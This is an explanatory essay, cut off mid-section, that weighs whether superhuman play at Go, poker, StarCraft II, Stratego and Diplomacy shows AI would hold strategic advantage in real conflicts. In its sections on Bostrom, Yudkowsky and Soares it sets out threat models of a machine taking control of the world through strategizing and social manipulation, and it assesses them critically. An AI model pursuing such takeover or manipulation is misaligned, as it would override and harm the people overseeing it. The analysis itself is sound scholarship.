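# Does superhuman play in games carry over to strategic advantage in the real world?

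## The argument from games and the terms it uses

Programs that play strategy games date from the 1950s, when the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel wrote one for checkers. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match, and since then programs have beaten leading players at Go, poker, the video game StarCraft II and the board game Stratego. Superhuman play means reliably beating the best human players under stated conditions, including time limits, the version of the game and how much each side can see.

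Some writers on AI take this record as evidence about strategic advantage in general, meaning the ability to get one's way against opponents through better choice and sequencing of actions, whatever resources each side starts with. If a program can out-plan every living chess player, a later one might out-plan a company, a government or an army. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. AI has passed the best humans in a series of ever richer strategy games.
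2. What won those games was strategic ability, not a peculiarity of the games.
3. The same or successor methods can produce that ability where rules and goals are open.
4. There, superior strategic ability gives a large advantage over humans as they would actually be equipped.

The conclusion that AI systems will out-strategize people in real conflicts depends on all four premises. Different writers supply different ones, and a person can fully accept the first and still reject the conclusion.

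The argument includes premise 2 because machines outperform people at many tasks without anyone drawing conclusions about power. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman point out that a ten-dollar calculator beats every human at arithmetic, a job NASA employed people to do until the 1960s, yet nobody feared a takeover by calculators. They give three reasons why game programs cause more worry. The programs need no human partner, their makers do not fully understand how they work, and their training rewards long-term results, so a chess program will give up its queen now to win later. Only the third reason has much to do with strategy.

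The last words of premise 4 also matter because a general or a chief executive, unlike a chess player in a match, may use any available software. Barak and Edelman therefore imagine two rival firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They doubt that the AI-run firm would have an overwhelming advantage, mainly because long-term outcomes are so hard for anyone to predict.

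### How the programs win

Three techniques account for most of the record, and noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show each of them at work.

Search means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. In noughts and crosses, a program can look all the way to the end of the game. It scores every finished board +1 if crosses wins, 0 if the game is drawn and −1 if crosses loses. It then works backwards, giving each earlier position the highest score among the positions one move ahead if crosses is to move, or the lowest if noughts is. The empty board scores 0, so the game is a draw if both sides play correctly. The same procedure shows that if crosses opens in a corner, noughts has to take the centre, because after any other reply crosses can force a win by making two threats at once. Chess has far too many continuations to search this way, so a chess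 program stops at some depth and estimates how good the positions there are.

Reinforcement learning is trial and error guided by a score. The program keeps a number for each position, an estimate of how the game will turn out from there, and does not need to look ahead. Every number starts at 0. After each game, the program moves each position's number slightly towards the number for the position that followed, and moves the last position's number towards the actual result. As a formula, the new value is the old value plus *a* × (next value − old value), where *a* is a small step such as 0.1. The number for a position from which crosses wins at once goes from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.19 after a second such win. Over many games, these changes spread back to the opening moves, and nobody has to tell the program which move was the mistake. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, used the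 same scores of plus one, zero and minus one for chess, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). No computer could store a number for every chess position, so AlphaZero replaced the table with a deep neural network, a large adjustable formula that can judge new positions by their similarity to ones it has met.

In self-play, a program plays very many games against copies of itself, with both sides moving at random at first. In noughts and crosses, a noughts player that answers a corner opening with an edge move goes unpunished for a while, because crosses has not yet found the winning reply. Once crosses finds it, the edge move starts to lose, the program lowers its estimate of that move's value, and noughts gradually switches to the centre. Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that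 in self-play “you can never rest, you must always improve”. The opponent is always about as strong as the learner, and only the computing budget limits the number of practice games.

### Bounded games and open-ended conflicts

Each of these techniques depends on something that strategy games provide ready-made. Search needs a list of the moves that either side could make, reinforcement learning needs a score, and self-play needs a setting where it is practical to play millions of games. The distinction between a bounded game and an open-ended conflict therefore matters a great deal to the argument.

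A bounded game is a contest with a complete list of legal moves, a stated winning condition and a definite end. In an open-ended conflict, nobody has fixed the possible moves, the parties, the goals or the end in advance. In practice, the two differ in whether the rules are complete, whether the objective is given, and whether a computer can simulate the contest accurately with little computing power. Most real contests fall between these extremes, and some resemble a bounded game in one of these respects and an open-ended conflict in another.

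| Contest | Rules | Objective | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Complete | Checkmate, with draws defined | Exact and almost free |
| Poker | Complete, though cards are hidden | Win chips | Exact, including the shuffle |
| Diplomacy | Complete for moves on the board, open for the talk between moves | Control a set number of territories, though players may agree a draw | Exact for the board, poor for human negotiators |
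| Military wargame | Written down, often with an umpire for whatever they omit | Set by the designer, often to learn something more than to win | Cheap if a computer runs it, with doubtful likeness to war |
| Company | Law forbids some moves, nobody lists the rest | Profit, survival and growth, which can conflict | Rough models only |
| War | No complete list, and new parties can join | Political aims that shift during the fighting | Rough models only, with few real cases to check them against |

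Poker shows that a game can have hidden information and still be bounded. Noam Brown, who helped to build the poker program Libratus, told Quanta Magazine that most strategic interactions in the real world involve hidden information, which chess lacks. Poker stays bounded however little each player sees, because a program can deal from a known deck, hide the cards from each copy of itself and learn by playing against those copies.

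Diplomacy, a board game about the great powers of Europe before the First World War, is a difficult case for the argument. Seven players move armies and fleets by fixed rules, but they win largely through promises made between turns, and no rule limits what one player may say to another. A program can simulate the map perfectly, but it cannot learn from the rules how people trust and resent each other. Playing against copies of itself may not teach it this either, because the copies may bargain in ways that no person would.

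Designers can make a wargame's rules as restrictive as they like, but each added restriction makes the game less like the war it represents. A program that masters a simulated war has mastered only somebody's model of war. Chess has no such gap, because a program that has learnt the simulated game has learnt the actual game. *Why AI Chess Champs Are Not Taking Over the World*, published by Mind Matters, an outlet that campaigns for human exceptionalism, cites the writer George Gilder for the point that in chess and Go the map is the territory. One can accept this point without sharing the outlet's wider views.

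The argument from games is hard to apply to companies, first because it is hard to judge whether a company has met its objective. Barak and Edelman separate work that can be judged on its own, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, from the strategy of a firm or a country, which nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. A chess game has a result within minutes, and the program can then play again. A firm carries out its strategy once, over years, and people may still disagree afterward about whether the strategy or the market caused the result.

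### Three kinds of transfer and a weaker inference

“Carrying over” from games can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

Transfer of the system means that the same trained program performs well at a task it was not trained for. The classic game programs show almost no transfer of this kind. Deep Blue could play only chess, and a network trained only on chess cannot play Go.

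Transfer of the method means that the same training recipe, applied afresh, produces a strong program for a new task. AlphaZero's recipe has a good record of this. Given the rules of chess or of shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, it produced programs that beat the best specialised software for each. But it started from the rules every time. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student in robotics at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that all these results came from settings that a computer can simulate perfectly. They show that the method is general across bounded games, but premise 3 is about what lies beyond such games.

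How relevant the game record is to premise 3 depends on what "successor" means. If it means only close relatives of search and self-play, the record is relevant, but the premise is more likely to be false. If it includes any AI technique that anyone may ever invent, the premise is much easier to believe, but mostly for reasons unrelated to games.

Transfer of the skill, by contrast, means that a general model gets better at other tasks because it was trained on games. An early hint came from IMPALA, a 2018 DeepMind system that learned 57 Atari games and 30 three-dimensional levels. Training on one game seemed to help it at others. All of those tasks were games, so the hint does not extend to business or war.

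A fourth inference uses the game record as evidence of headroom, the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. People had studied chess and Go for centuries, with prizes and fame for the winners, yet their best play turned out to be far from the limit. Human strategy in politics and war may be equally far from its limit. This inference is weaker than any claim of transfer, because it suggests only that better strategies may exist and gives no reason to think that a particular program or method would find them.

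A commenter under *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ranks games by how much room they leave to play better than people do. Noughts and crosses leaves none, because people can solve it by hand. Chess is beyond them, and the "general Game of Life" is so much further beyond them that, the commenter concludes, even a small advantage in intelligence would probably be decisive. Another participant replies that people act in the world under great uncertainty, so a cleverer player may come out ahead only on average and over a very long time, which is little help in a single struggle. This is a real gap in the commenter's argument, because a harder task doesn't always give intelligence a larger advantage. For example, picking next week's lottery numbers is about as hard as a task can be, but a genius would do no better at it than anyone else.

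François Chollet, a deep-learning researcher then at Google, also warned in the same 2018 article against reading too much into these victories, arguing that humans are not very good at games. If he is right, the margin in chess may reflect human weakness at chess in particular. People have had far more practice at alliances, bluff and persuasion than at calculating twelve moves ahead on a grid, so they may be closer to the limit of possible skill in those areas, but chess results can't show whether they are.

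### What Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares claim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave premise 4 its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists six “superpowers” that would matter to a machine trying to take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Strategizing includes planning, forecasting and setting priorities. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* describes its use as “for achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition”. The guide adds that Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. A strategizing superpower would therefore bring a large advantage almost by definition, and the open question is whether any machine could have one.

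Bostrom considers Elo ratings, the numbers that rank chess players by strength, as a measure of superintelligence, but rejects them because one could not tell from a score what the system could get done in the world. He bases his case on the human species rather than on games, and attributes its dominance over other animals to a slightly expanded set of mental faculties. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a reply by the computer scientist Ernest Davis that brains grew much more before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. Davis suggests that a supercomputer might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse.

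Games appear more often in the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) lists AlphaGo's 2016 victory among five jumps in AI capability since 2012, along with advances in image recognition and language models. The list is evidence of fast progress and gives no special importance to chess or Go.

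Their online supplement to the book comes closer to premise 3. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* they contrast Deep Blue, which could not even play checkers, with the algorithms behind AlphaGo, a variant of which later broke records in chess and excelled at Atari games. They conclude that some methods are much more general than others, but say outright that the newer ones still could not fetch milk from the store. So they claim that the method transfers, by degrees. The same page gives the plainest version of the headroom inference, which is that superhuman chess is demonstrably possible and people cannot reach it unaided.

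Stockfish, a leading chess engine, illustrates two further points. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, also in the supplement, divides the work of intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering events towards a chosen outcome. It gives Stockfish as an example of steering in one narrow domain, where the engine brings about checkmate whatever the human tries. The second point, about motive, comes from a passage in the book that Lawfare quotes. The passage describes how Stockfish defends its pieces, lays traps and wins, and proposes calling this “wanting” to win. The argument there is that training for success produces goal-directed behaviour, which is a separate question from how strong that behaviour would be outside chess.

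Writers in this literature also use chess to show that an outcome can be predictable even when the steps leading to it are not, and readers often mistake this for the argument from games. Arbital's *Deep Blue*, an entry in a wiki that holds much of Yudkowsky's writing on AI, presents the program as an example of "Vingean uncertainty", the idea that nobody can predict the exact actions of an agent smarter than themselves. An amateur who plays Stockfish cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in their introduction with a lottery ticket that will almost certainly lose and an ice cube that will melt in hot water, though no one could calculate exactly how. They call such forecasts "easy calls" and include among them the forecast that humanity will go extinct if anyone builds superintelligence soon with methods like today's.

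The Stockfish analogy is a fair reply to the demand for a detailed story of how AI would win, since the lack of a story doesn't prove safety. But it doesn't support premises 3 or 4, because it assumes that the machine is superior in the contest. The amateur can be sure of losing to Stockfish because the engine has beaten so many stronger players at chess, and no comparable record exists for war.

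## What game-playing systems have won, from AlphaGo to Ataraxos

Match results can test premise 1, that AI has passed the best humans in a series of ever richer strategy games. "Ever richer" is a loose description, because a later game can add some difficulties but lack others that an earlier game had. Stratego hides far more from its players than poker does, but they take turns. Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, runs in real time, and AI researchers took it on years before their systems mastered Stratego.

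| Game | Systems | Hidden information | Real time | Teams | Possible courses of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | AlphaGo, AlphaZero | None | No | No | About 10³⁶⁰ |
| Two-player poker | Libratus | Two cards, so 1,326 possible hands | No | No | About 10¹⁶⁴ |
| Six-player poker | Pluribus | Two cards for each of five opponents | No | No | Larger still |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | Whatever one's own team cannot see | Yes | Five against five | No standard count |
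| StarCraft II | AlphaStar | Whatever one's own units cannot see | Yes | No | No standard count |
| Stratego | DeepNash, Ataraxos | The identity of 40 pieces, in more than 10³³ possible arrangements | No | No | About 10⁵³⁵ |

The figures for poker and Stratego in the last column come from Popular Science's *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego*, and the figure for Go comes from TweakTown's *AI taught to play video game by Google*, which cites DeepMind. Both outlets call these game states, but the figure for Go must count the ways a game can unfold, because a Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, and so allows at most 3³⁶¹ or about 10¹⁷² arrangements. Such numbers are a poor guide to how hard a game is for a machine. Machines beat the best Go players before they beat the best poker players, even though poker's number is far smaller.

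### Go, chess and shogi

DeepMind trained one of AlphaGo's neural networks on about 30 million positions to predict the next move of strong human players, then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. It trained a second network on self-play games to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo searched ahead, concentrating on moves that the first network rated as plausible and using the second to judge the resulting positions.

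In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who held 18 world titles, by four games to one. CHIP's *Padł ostatni bastion. AI pokonało ludzkość w grze Stratego* (2026) gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 for the thirty-seventh move of the second game, which was AlphaGo's own estimate of the chance that a human would play it. The move turned out to be excellent. Five games are a small sample, and Lee won the fourth after a surprising move that AlphaGo answered badly. The case for superhuman play became much stronger in May 2017, when an improved version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0. Researchers later found blind spots in other strong Go programs.

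AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learns only by playing against itself and searches ahead at every move. Training shifts its network's first guesses about good moves towards the moves the search preferred, and its estimates of who is winning towards the actual result. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from. According to Spider's Web's *AI nauczyła się blefować. Najlepsi ludzie nie dali jej rady* (2026), AlphaZero surpassed the best chess engines after a few hours of this training.

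In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. Chess programmers had objected to an earlier match in which Stockfish had little memory and a fixed one minute per move, so for this one DeepMind gave Stockfish tournament conditions. No human champion played AlphaZero in a match. The claim that it is superhuman rests on its wins over engines that no person can beat, which is good evidence in chess.

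### Poker

In chess and Go, a program can look for the best move in the current position. This does not work in poker, because opponents would soon learn to fold against a player who bet only with strong cards. Good players have to bluff sometimes, and how often they should depends on how often the opponent calls.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University therefore designed their program Libratus to approach an equilibrium strategy. Players' strategies are in equilibrium when nobody can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to pick each option at random a third of the time. Two-player poker, like rock-paper-scissors, is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. But it may also fail to profit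 from bad play. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it gains nothing on average against an opponent who always picks rock.

Scientific American's *Humans Fold* recounts how Libratus beat four poker professionals over 120,000 hands at a casino in 2017. Libratus finished about 1.77 million chips ahead, or 14.7 big blinds (the larger of poker's two forced bets) per 100 hands. The organisers dealt mirrored cards to pairs of professionals to cancel out much of the luck. They also reset both players' chips after every hand, so nobody had to protect a shrinking stack, as players do in an ordinary tournament. Libratus had first computed a rough strategy for a simplified version of poker that treated similar hands and similar bets as the same. During each hand, it computed a finer strategy for the rest of play. Overnight, it added detail for the bet sizes its opponents had used most.

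In 2019, Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus achieved the same result with more players, which Sandholm told Scientific American he had never imagined seeing in his lifetime. With six players, searching to the end of a hand takes too much computing, so Pluribus looked only two or three rounds ahead and assumed that each opponent would continue with one of four possible strategies (Fortune, 2019). It played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands. The standard error was about 2.5, even after a correction for luck, so the evidence is much weaker than for Libratus. Pluribus also had less theoretical support, because with more than two players an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose.

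### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

OpenAI Five played Dota 2 with five copies of one neural network, each controlling one character, or hero, on its team. The network learned by self-play and chose its actions without search. OpenAI's engineers rewarded it for winning and for intermediate gains such as gold and kills, and gradually made each hero's reward depend more on how the whole team did.

IMD's *Is OpenAI the future of artificial intelligence?* stresses that OpenAI's Dota 2 system had beaten professionals only under restricted rules, with few characters and some options switched off. When OpenAI lifted the last major restriction, the system lost both its games against top players at The International, the game's main tournament, in August 2018. The following April it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. That match still allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, and the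 system received the state of the game as numbers rather than reading it from a screen. The system therefore played a reduced version of Dota 2 at a superhuman level. Two games alone would be little evidence for this, but OpenAI then opened the system to the public for a few days, and it won more than 99% of over 7,000 games.

DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a game in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and fights on a map that is mostly out of sight. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from recorded games. DeepMind then had many versions of it play each other in a league, where some trained to beat all the others and some trained only to find weaknesses in the leading versions. The league helps prevent a common failure of self-play, in which a program learns to beat its latest copy and forgets how to beat older ones.

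In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two StarCraft II professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. Both series used a single map and only one of the game's three races. AlphaStar could also see everything visible to its units at once, while a person has to move a camera around the map. In January 2019 Komincz won a game against a version that had to use the camera. For AlphaStar's final test later that year, DeepMind kept the camera, limited the rate of actions and had it play all three races on the public ladder. DeepMind said this version could beat 99.8% of human players, Fortune (2019) reported. The best players are in the remaining 0.2%, so StarCraft II doesn't count as a game in which AI has passed the best humans under comparable conditions.

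### Stratego and the claims for DeepNash

In Stratego, two players each set out 40 pieces on their own side of a ten-by-ten board, with the faces turned away from the opponent. Most are soldiers of different ranks, and the rest are a flag and bombs, which cannot move. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see the two faces, and the lower-ranked piece normally comes off the board. A player wins by capturing the flag or by leaving the opponent without a legal move.

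The poker methods do not scale to this game because their cost grows with the number of things a player might be hiding. A poker opponent has one of 1,326 hands, whereas a Stratego opponent has one of more than 10³³ arrangements. (Press reports that give 10⁶⁶ are counting both players' arrangements together.)

DeepMind's DeepNash, from 2022, avoided the problem by playing without search. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces its training method to evolutionary game theory. While the program plays against itself, a penalty discourages it from straying far from a reference strategy, which stabilizes the learning. Once the program's strategy settles, it becomes the new reference and the process repeats, gradually moving the program towards an equilibrium strategy.

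Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) introduced DeepNash in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* and announced that Stratego “has now been mastered”. The program had won 42 of 50 games against people on the website Gravon and reached its top three, according to The Decoder. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) dispute that this showed play at the level of the top humans. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and the remaining opponents did not know that they were facing a program, or that its strategy was fixed and could be probed for weaknesses. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program and so have an interest in this question, but a later result supports them. At the 2023 World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including most of its games against the highest-ranked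 players it met.

### How Ataraxos works

A team from four American universities built the rival program, Ataraxos. The team released its paper as a preprint in November 2025, and *Nature* published it on 1 October 2026, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*. Ataraxos combines self-play with search, as AlphaZero does, and adds a network that estimates what the opponent is hiding.

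Self-play trains two networks together, starting from only the rules. A setup network places the 40 pieces one at a time, and a move network plays the game from there. Training adjusts both networks based on the result of each game. Hidden information makes this kind of learning unstable. If the program usually hides its flag on the left, for example, its copy learns to attack there. The program then moves the flag to the right, the copy follows, and the two can repeat this cycle without improving.

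Sokota and colleagues prevent this with a penalty that keeps the program's choices close to random. The penalty is strong early in training, while the program learns in large steps. Later they weaken the penalty and shrink the steps together. If the penalty fades too quickly, the program improves fast at first but then settles into predictable play, which leaves it easy to exploit and hardly able to learn more. The program never reaches its full strength if the penalty fades too slowly.

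After self-play ends, the researchers train the third network, called the belief network, on games between copies of the finished program. These games record the true identity of every piece, so the network can learn to predict the hidden pieces from what a player would have seen. It guesses the opponent's pieces one at a time, taking its earlier guesses into account, to produce complete, plausible arrangements. For example, a piece that retreats from every threat may be more likely to be valuable, though bluffing makes this less certain.

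To choose a move, Ataraxos draws a set of these arrangements and tries each candidate move on them. The move network then plays both sides for up to 40 moves, and Ataraxos averages its estimates of the resulting positions. In the matches, it ran 1,000 of these trial games per decision, which took about 1.26 seconds on average.

Simply taking the move with the highest average would be a mistake. Ataraxos instead chooses a probability for every legal move so as to make the following score as high as possible:

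score = average value of the moves − 0.02 × distance from the move network's probabilities − 0.002 × distance from random play

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose there are only two moves, the network and random play both give them even chances, and their values from the trial games are 0.52 and 0.50. Under the formula, Ataraxos plays the better move about 71% of the time. If that move were worth 0.60, Ataraxos would play it about 99% of the time. The program's choice therefore becomes more predictable as the difference in value grows.

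Sokota and colleagues measured what each part adds in Elo points. Most of the playing strength was already in the move network produced by self-play, which scored 2095 on its own. The full search raised this to 2218, which means the full program would win about two thirds of its games against the network alone. With the first penalty in the formula set to zero, the score fell to 1733, well below that of the network without search, because the search relied too much on quirks of its own network that other opponents do not share. Replacing the learned beliefs with cruder ones, as if the opponent had been moving at random, gave 2148. The uncertainty ranges for this score and the full program's just overlap, so the belief network's contribution is less certain than the system's description might suggest.

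### The series against Pim Niemeijer

In July 2025, Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. If each of the 16 decided games had been a coin toss, a result at least this good would occur about once in 3,900 matches. Sokota and colleagues caution that the games were not independent, because Niemeijer could change his approach during the match.

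The conditions mostly favoured him. The series lasted three weeks, which gave him time to prepare and rest. He received $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He also knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so any weakness he found in one game would still be there in the next. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program.

The time limit may have helped Ataraxos. Each player had 15 minutes plus three seconds per move. According to Popular Science, a typical game lasts more than 380 moves, so a person who makes half of them has under eight seconds for each on average. This time limit is the default on the main website for online competition, so the match was fair by the standards of the game. But it does not show how large the margin would be if people had much longer to think.

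In August 2025 the team let visitors to the World Championship play against Ataraxos, which won 38 games and lost 2. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) and RMF24's *Rywale bez szans. Sztuczna inteligencja ograła najlepszych w kolejnej grze strategicznej* both give the score as 39–2, and Infobae describes the opponents as top-level players. Sokota and colleagues say only that anyone attending could play, so these games are better evidence of strength against a range of styles than against elite players.

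Training Ataraxos took 16 Nvidia H100 processors for a week and 4 more for four days. Sokota and colleagues estimate that this cost less than $8,000 in 2025 prices, compared with $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. Their DeepNash estimate relies partly on one DeepNash author's memory of how long training took, and neither figure includes salaries or experiments before the final run. They proposed a match between the two programs, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

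Small teams now also get strong results in games with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for an online game of armies and hidden territory in seven days on four GPUs. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months of public play. Some gaps remain even in bounded games. Clubic notes that the program that beat world champions at bridge in 2022 played without the bidding phase, and that the Diplomacy program Cicero reached only the top 10% of an online league.

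### One recipe for several games

Sokota and colleagues applied the techniques behind Ataraxos to three more games. One was Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces a side. They began testing before the belief network had finished training, so the first program played without search. It beat Axel Hangg, ranked fourth in the world, 29–17 and Sébastien Crot, ranked third, 36–12. It beat Niemeijer, who is also ranked first at this version, by only 26–21, which could easily be luck. After search was added, the program beat him 31–14.

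The new program set a record in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see every hand but their own. Its two-player version averaged 24.65 points out of 25. But it played only with copies of itself, which can develop conventions that no person would understand. In dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, it beat the best existing programs but did not play against people. Only the Barrage results therefore count as superhuman play.

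AlphaZero's versions for chess, shogi and Go had already shown the same pattern for games without hidden information. They differed little except in the rules and how the network represented the board. The shogi version won about 91% of its games against the champion program Elmo, and the Go version won 61% against a successor of AlphaGo.

Only the method carried over each time. Ataraxos, which CHIP calls flexible because it also plays Hanabi and dou dizhu, uses separately trained networks for each game. The networks that beat Niemeijer at Stratego take the squares of a Stratego board as input and could not receive a hand of cards. Applying the method to a new game also takes expert work. For Stratego, the researchers wrote a simulator that handles millions of positions a second, and decided to split the game between two networks with different designs and settings.

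### What the builders hope for

The people who build these programs usually present them as steps towards practical uses. Brown told Fortune (2019) that the techniques behind Pluribus might be useful in business negotiations and cybersecurity, though neither he nor Facebook, where he worked, had immediate plans to sell them. DeepMind suggested that the methods behind DeepNash could be used in traffic management. Swissinfo's *Un modelo de IA se impone a los mejores jugadores* lists commercial negotiations, cybersecurity and military manoeuvres as future uses the researchers see for Ataraxos.

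None of these hopes is backed by a test outside games. Gabriele Farina of MIT, who co-wrote the Ataraxos paper, said in remarks quoted by RMF24 that there is still a long way to go, and that before anyone uses such a system, people must be able to judge the grounds for its recommendations and have the final say. The paper claims that practical AI is within reach for many strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". This condition excludes most of what the press reports mention, unless someone first builds a good simulator of a negotiation or a war.

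The team responds that the gap between board games and real problems is smaller than it looks, because work on any real problem starts with a simplified model of it (Ars Technica, quoted in MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI—until now*). Planners already use such models, but a strong player will exploit everything in the model, including its mistakes, so a method that plays the model better can make an error in it more harmful.

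### Speed, precision and strategy

A system can win a strategy game by carrying out a familiar strategy better than its opponent can. In one of its games against Komincz, AlphaStar surrounded his army with soldiers that can teleport short distances, attacked from three sides at once and pulled wounded soldiers back just before they died. It averaged fewer actions per minute than Komincz, but during battles its rate rose above 1,000, with a precision no human could match using a mouse. Human players have long used the same soldiers in much the same way, but they can't do it as well on three fronts.

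The argument from games requires a strategic advantage that comes from choosing and ordering actions better. Precise execution affects which choices are good, since an army that never wastes a soldier can safely make attacks that a clumsier army can't. But a win that depends on precise execution is weak evidence that the program would out-plan someone whose orders were carried out equally well. DeepMind later limited AlphaStar's actions and camera view, which made the games a fairer test of planning, and under those limits AlphaStar did not show that it could beat the very best players. The comparison is imperfect because the later version also had to play all three races against a much wider range of opponents.

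Turn-based games separate planning from execution much better. Ataraxos needs no dexterity to move a piece, and players who faced it told Sokota and colleagues that it was better than people at strategic skills such as long-term positional play, defending and turning small advantages into wins. It held back its scouts, which are weak but fast pieces, until much later in the game than people do. It avoided some common bluffs but used others that experts consider too risky. Infobae quotes Farina as saying that a person may become alarmed when their most valuable piece is exposed, while the program neither overreacts nor gives its secrets away.

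Farina said in an earlier MIT News article that machines are now “far better at bluffing than humans”. Bluffing here means acting on weak and strong pieces in the right proportions, so that the opponent cannot tell them apart. Ataraxos did this without studying Niemeijer. Its belief network estimates the hidden pieces as if they belonged to a copy of Ataraxos, and that copy also makes the opponent's moves in its trial games. This is reasonable in a two-player game where one side can gain only at the other's expense, because a strategy close to equilibrium is then hard for anyone to beat. A negotiator cannot rely on this approach, because a deal depends on what the other party wants and is prepared to believe.

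## Cicero and games with more than two sides

Libratus and Ataraxos benefit from a guarantee that holds only in two-player zero-sum games. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a value, an average result that each side can secure no matter how well the other plays. An equilibrium strategy secures at least that value, even against an opponent who knows its probabilities.

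In rock-paper-scissors the value is zero. A player who picks each option a third of the time wins, loses and draws equally often whatever the opponent plays, so the opponent can't do better by mixing the three. But if a player picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses only a quarter.

An equilibrium strategy requires no knowledge of the opponent, so a program can learn it entirely from self-play. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Science*, 2022) states that some self-play algorithms will solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and a large enough network.

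### Three players and a dollar

The guarantee disappears when a third player joins. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have a dollar to divide, and each secretly names a partner. If two name each other, they get 50 cents each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, each gets a third of the dollar. The total is always one dollar, so any gain still comes out of somebody else's share.

If Ann and Ben name each other, neither can gain by switching alone, and Cara gets nothing whichever name she writes down. The three are in equilibrium, and Cara has made no mistake. No strategy guarantees her any money, because the other two can always name each other.

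Open bargaining does not make Cara safe either. She can offer Ann 60 cents to change sides, leaving 40 for herself, but then Ben, who is left with nothing, can offer Cara more than 40. However the three divide the dollar, somebody gets part of it, so the other two together have less than a dollar and could both gain by making their own deal. Who ends up with the money depends on who trusts whom, which the rules of the game do not specify.

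Self-play can also lead copies of a program to settle on a convention that people do not share, as noted for Hanabi. In the dollar game, for example, the first two players in alphabetical order might always pair up. Bakhtin and colleagues report that in Diplomacy without messages, a self-play algorithm that was superhuman in two-player versions did poorly in games with several people, because its moves did not fit what human allies expected.

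Pluribus learned six-player poker by self-play and beat professionals, but Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that self-play worked because poker gives players few opportunities to cooperate. They also count Dota 2 as effectively a two-player game, since teammates can share all their information.

### The rules of Diplomacy

The Diplomacy board is a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. If nobody reaches 18, the survivors can agree to a draw, or the game stops at a turn limit and the players score by the centres they hold.

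On each turn the seven players talk privately in pairs, then simultaneously issue one order for each army or fleet. All units are equally strong, so an attack on an occupied territory fails unless another unit, which may belong to another player, supports it. Players start with only three or four units, so it is hard to make much progress without a neighbour's help, but no rule obliges a neighbour to keep a promise.

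### How Cicero chooses its moves and messages

A team at Meta built Cicero. Its members included Noam Brown, who had worked on Libratus and Pluribus, and Gabriele Farina, who later worked on Ataraxos. Cicero combines a planner that chooses orders with a language model that writes messages. The team had records of 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net, about 40,000 of which included the players' messages, 12.9 million in all.

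Cicero first predicts what the other players will do. A network trained on the human games estimates how likely each order is, given the board and the conversation so far. A program that relied only on this imitation of human play would be easy to manipulate. The Decoder's *Meta's Diplomacy AI can negotiate, persuade and cooperate* repeats an example from Meta in which an opponent could get such a program to leave Paris by writing that they were glad it had agreed to go.

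The planner therefore corrects the prediction by assuming that each player wants a good result but also tends to play as people usually do. It scores a player's possible strategies like this:

score = expected result − λ × distance from predicted human play

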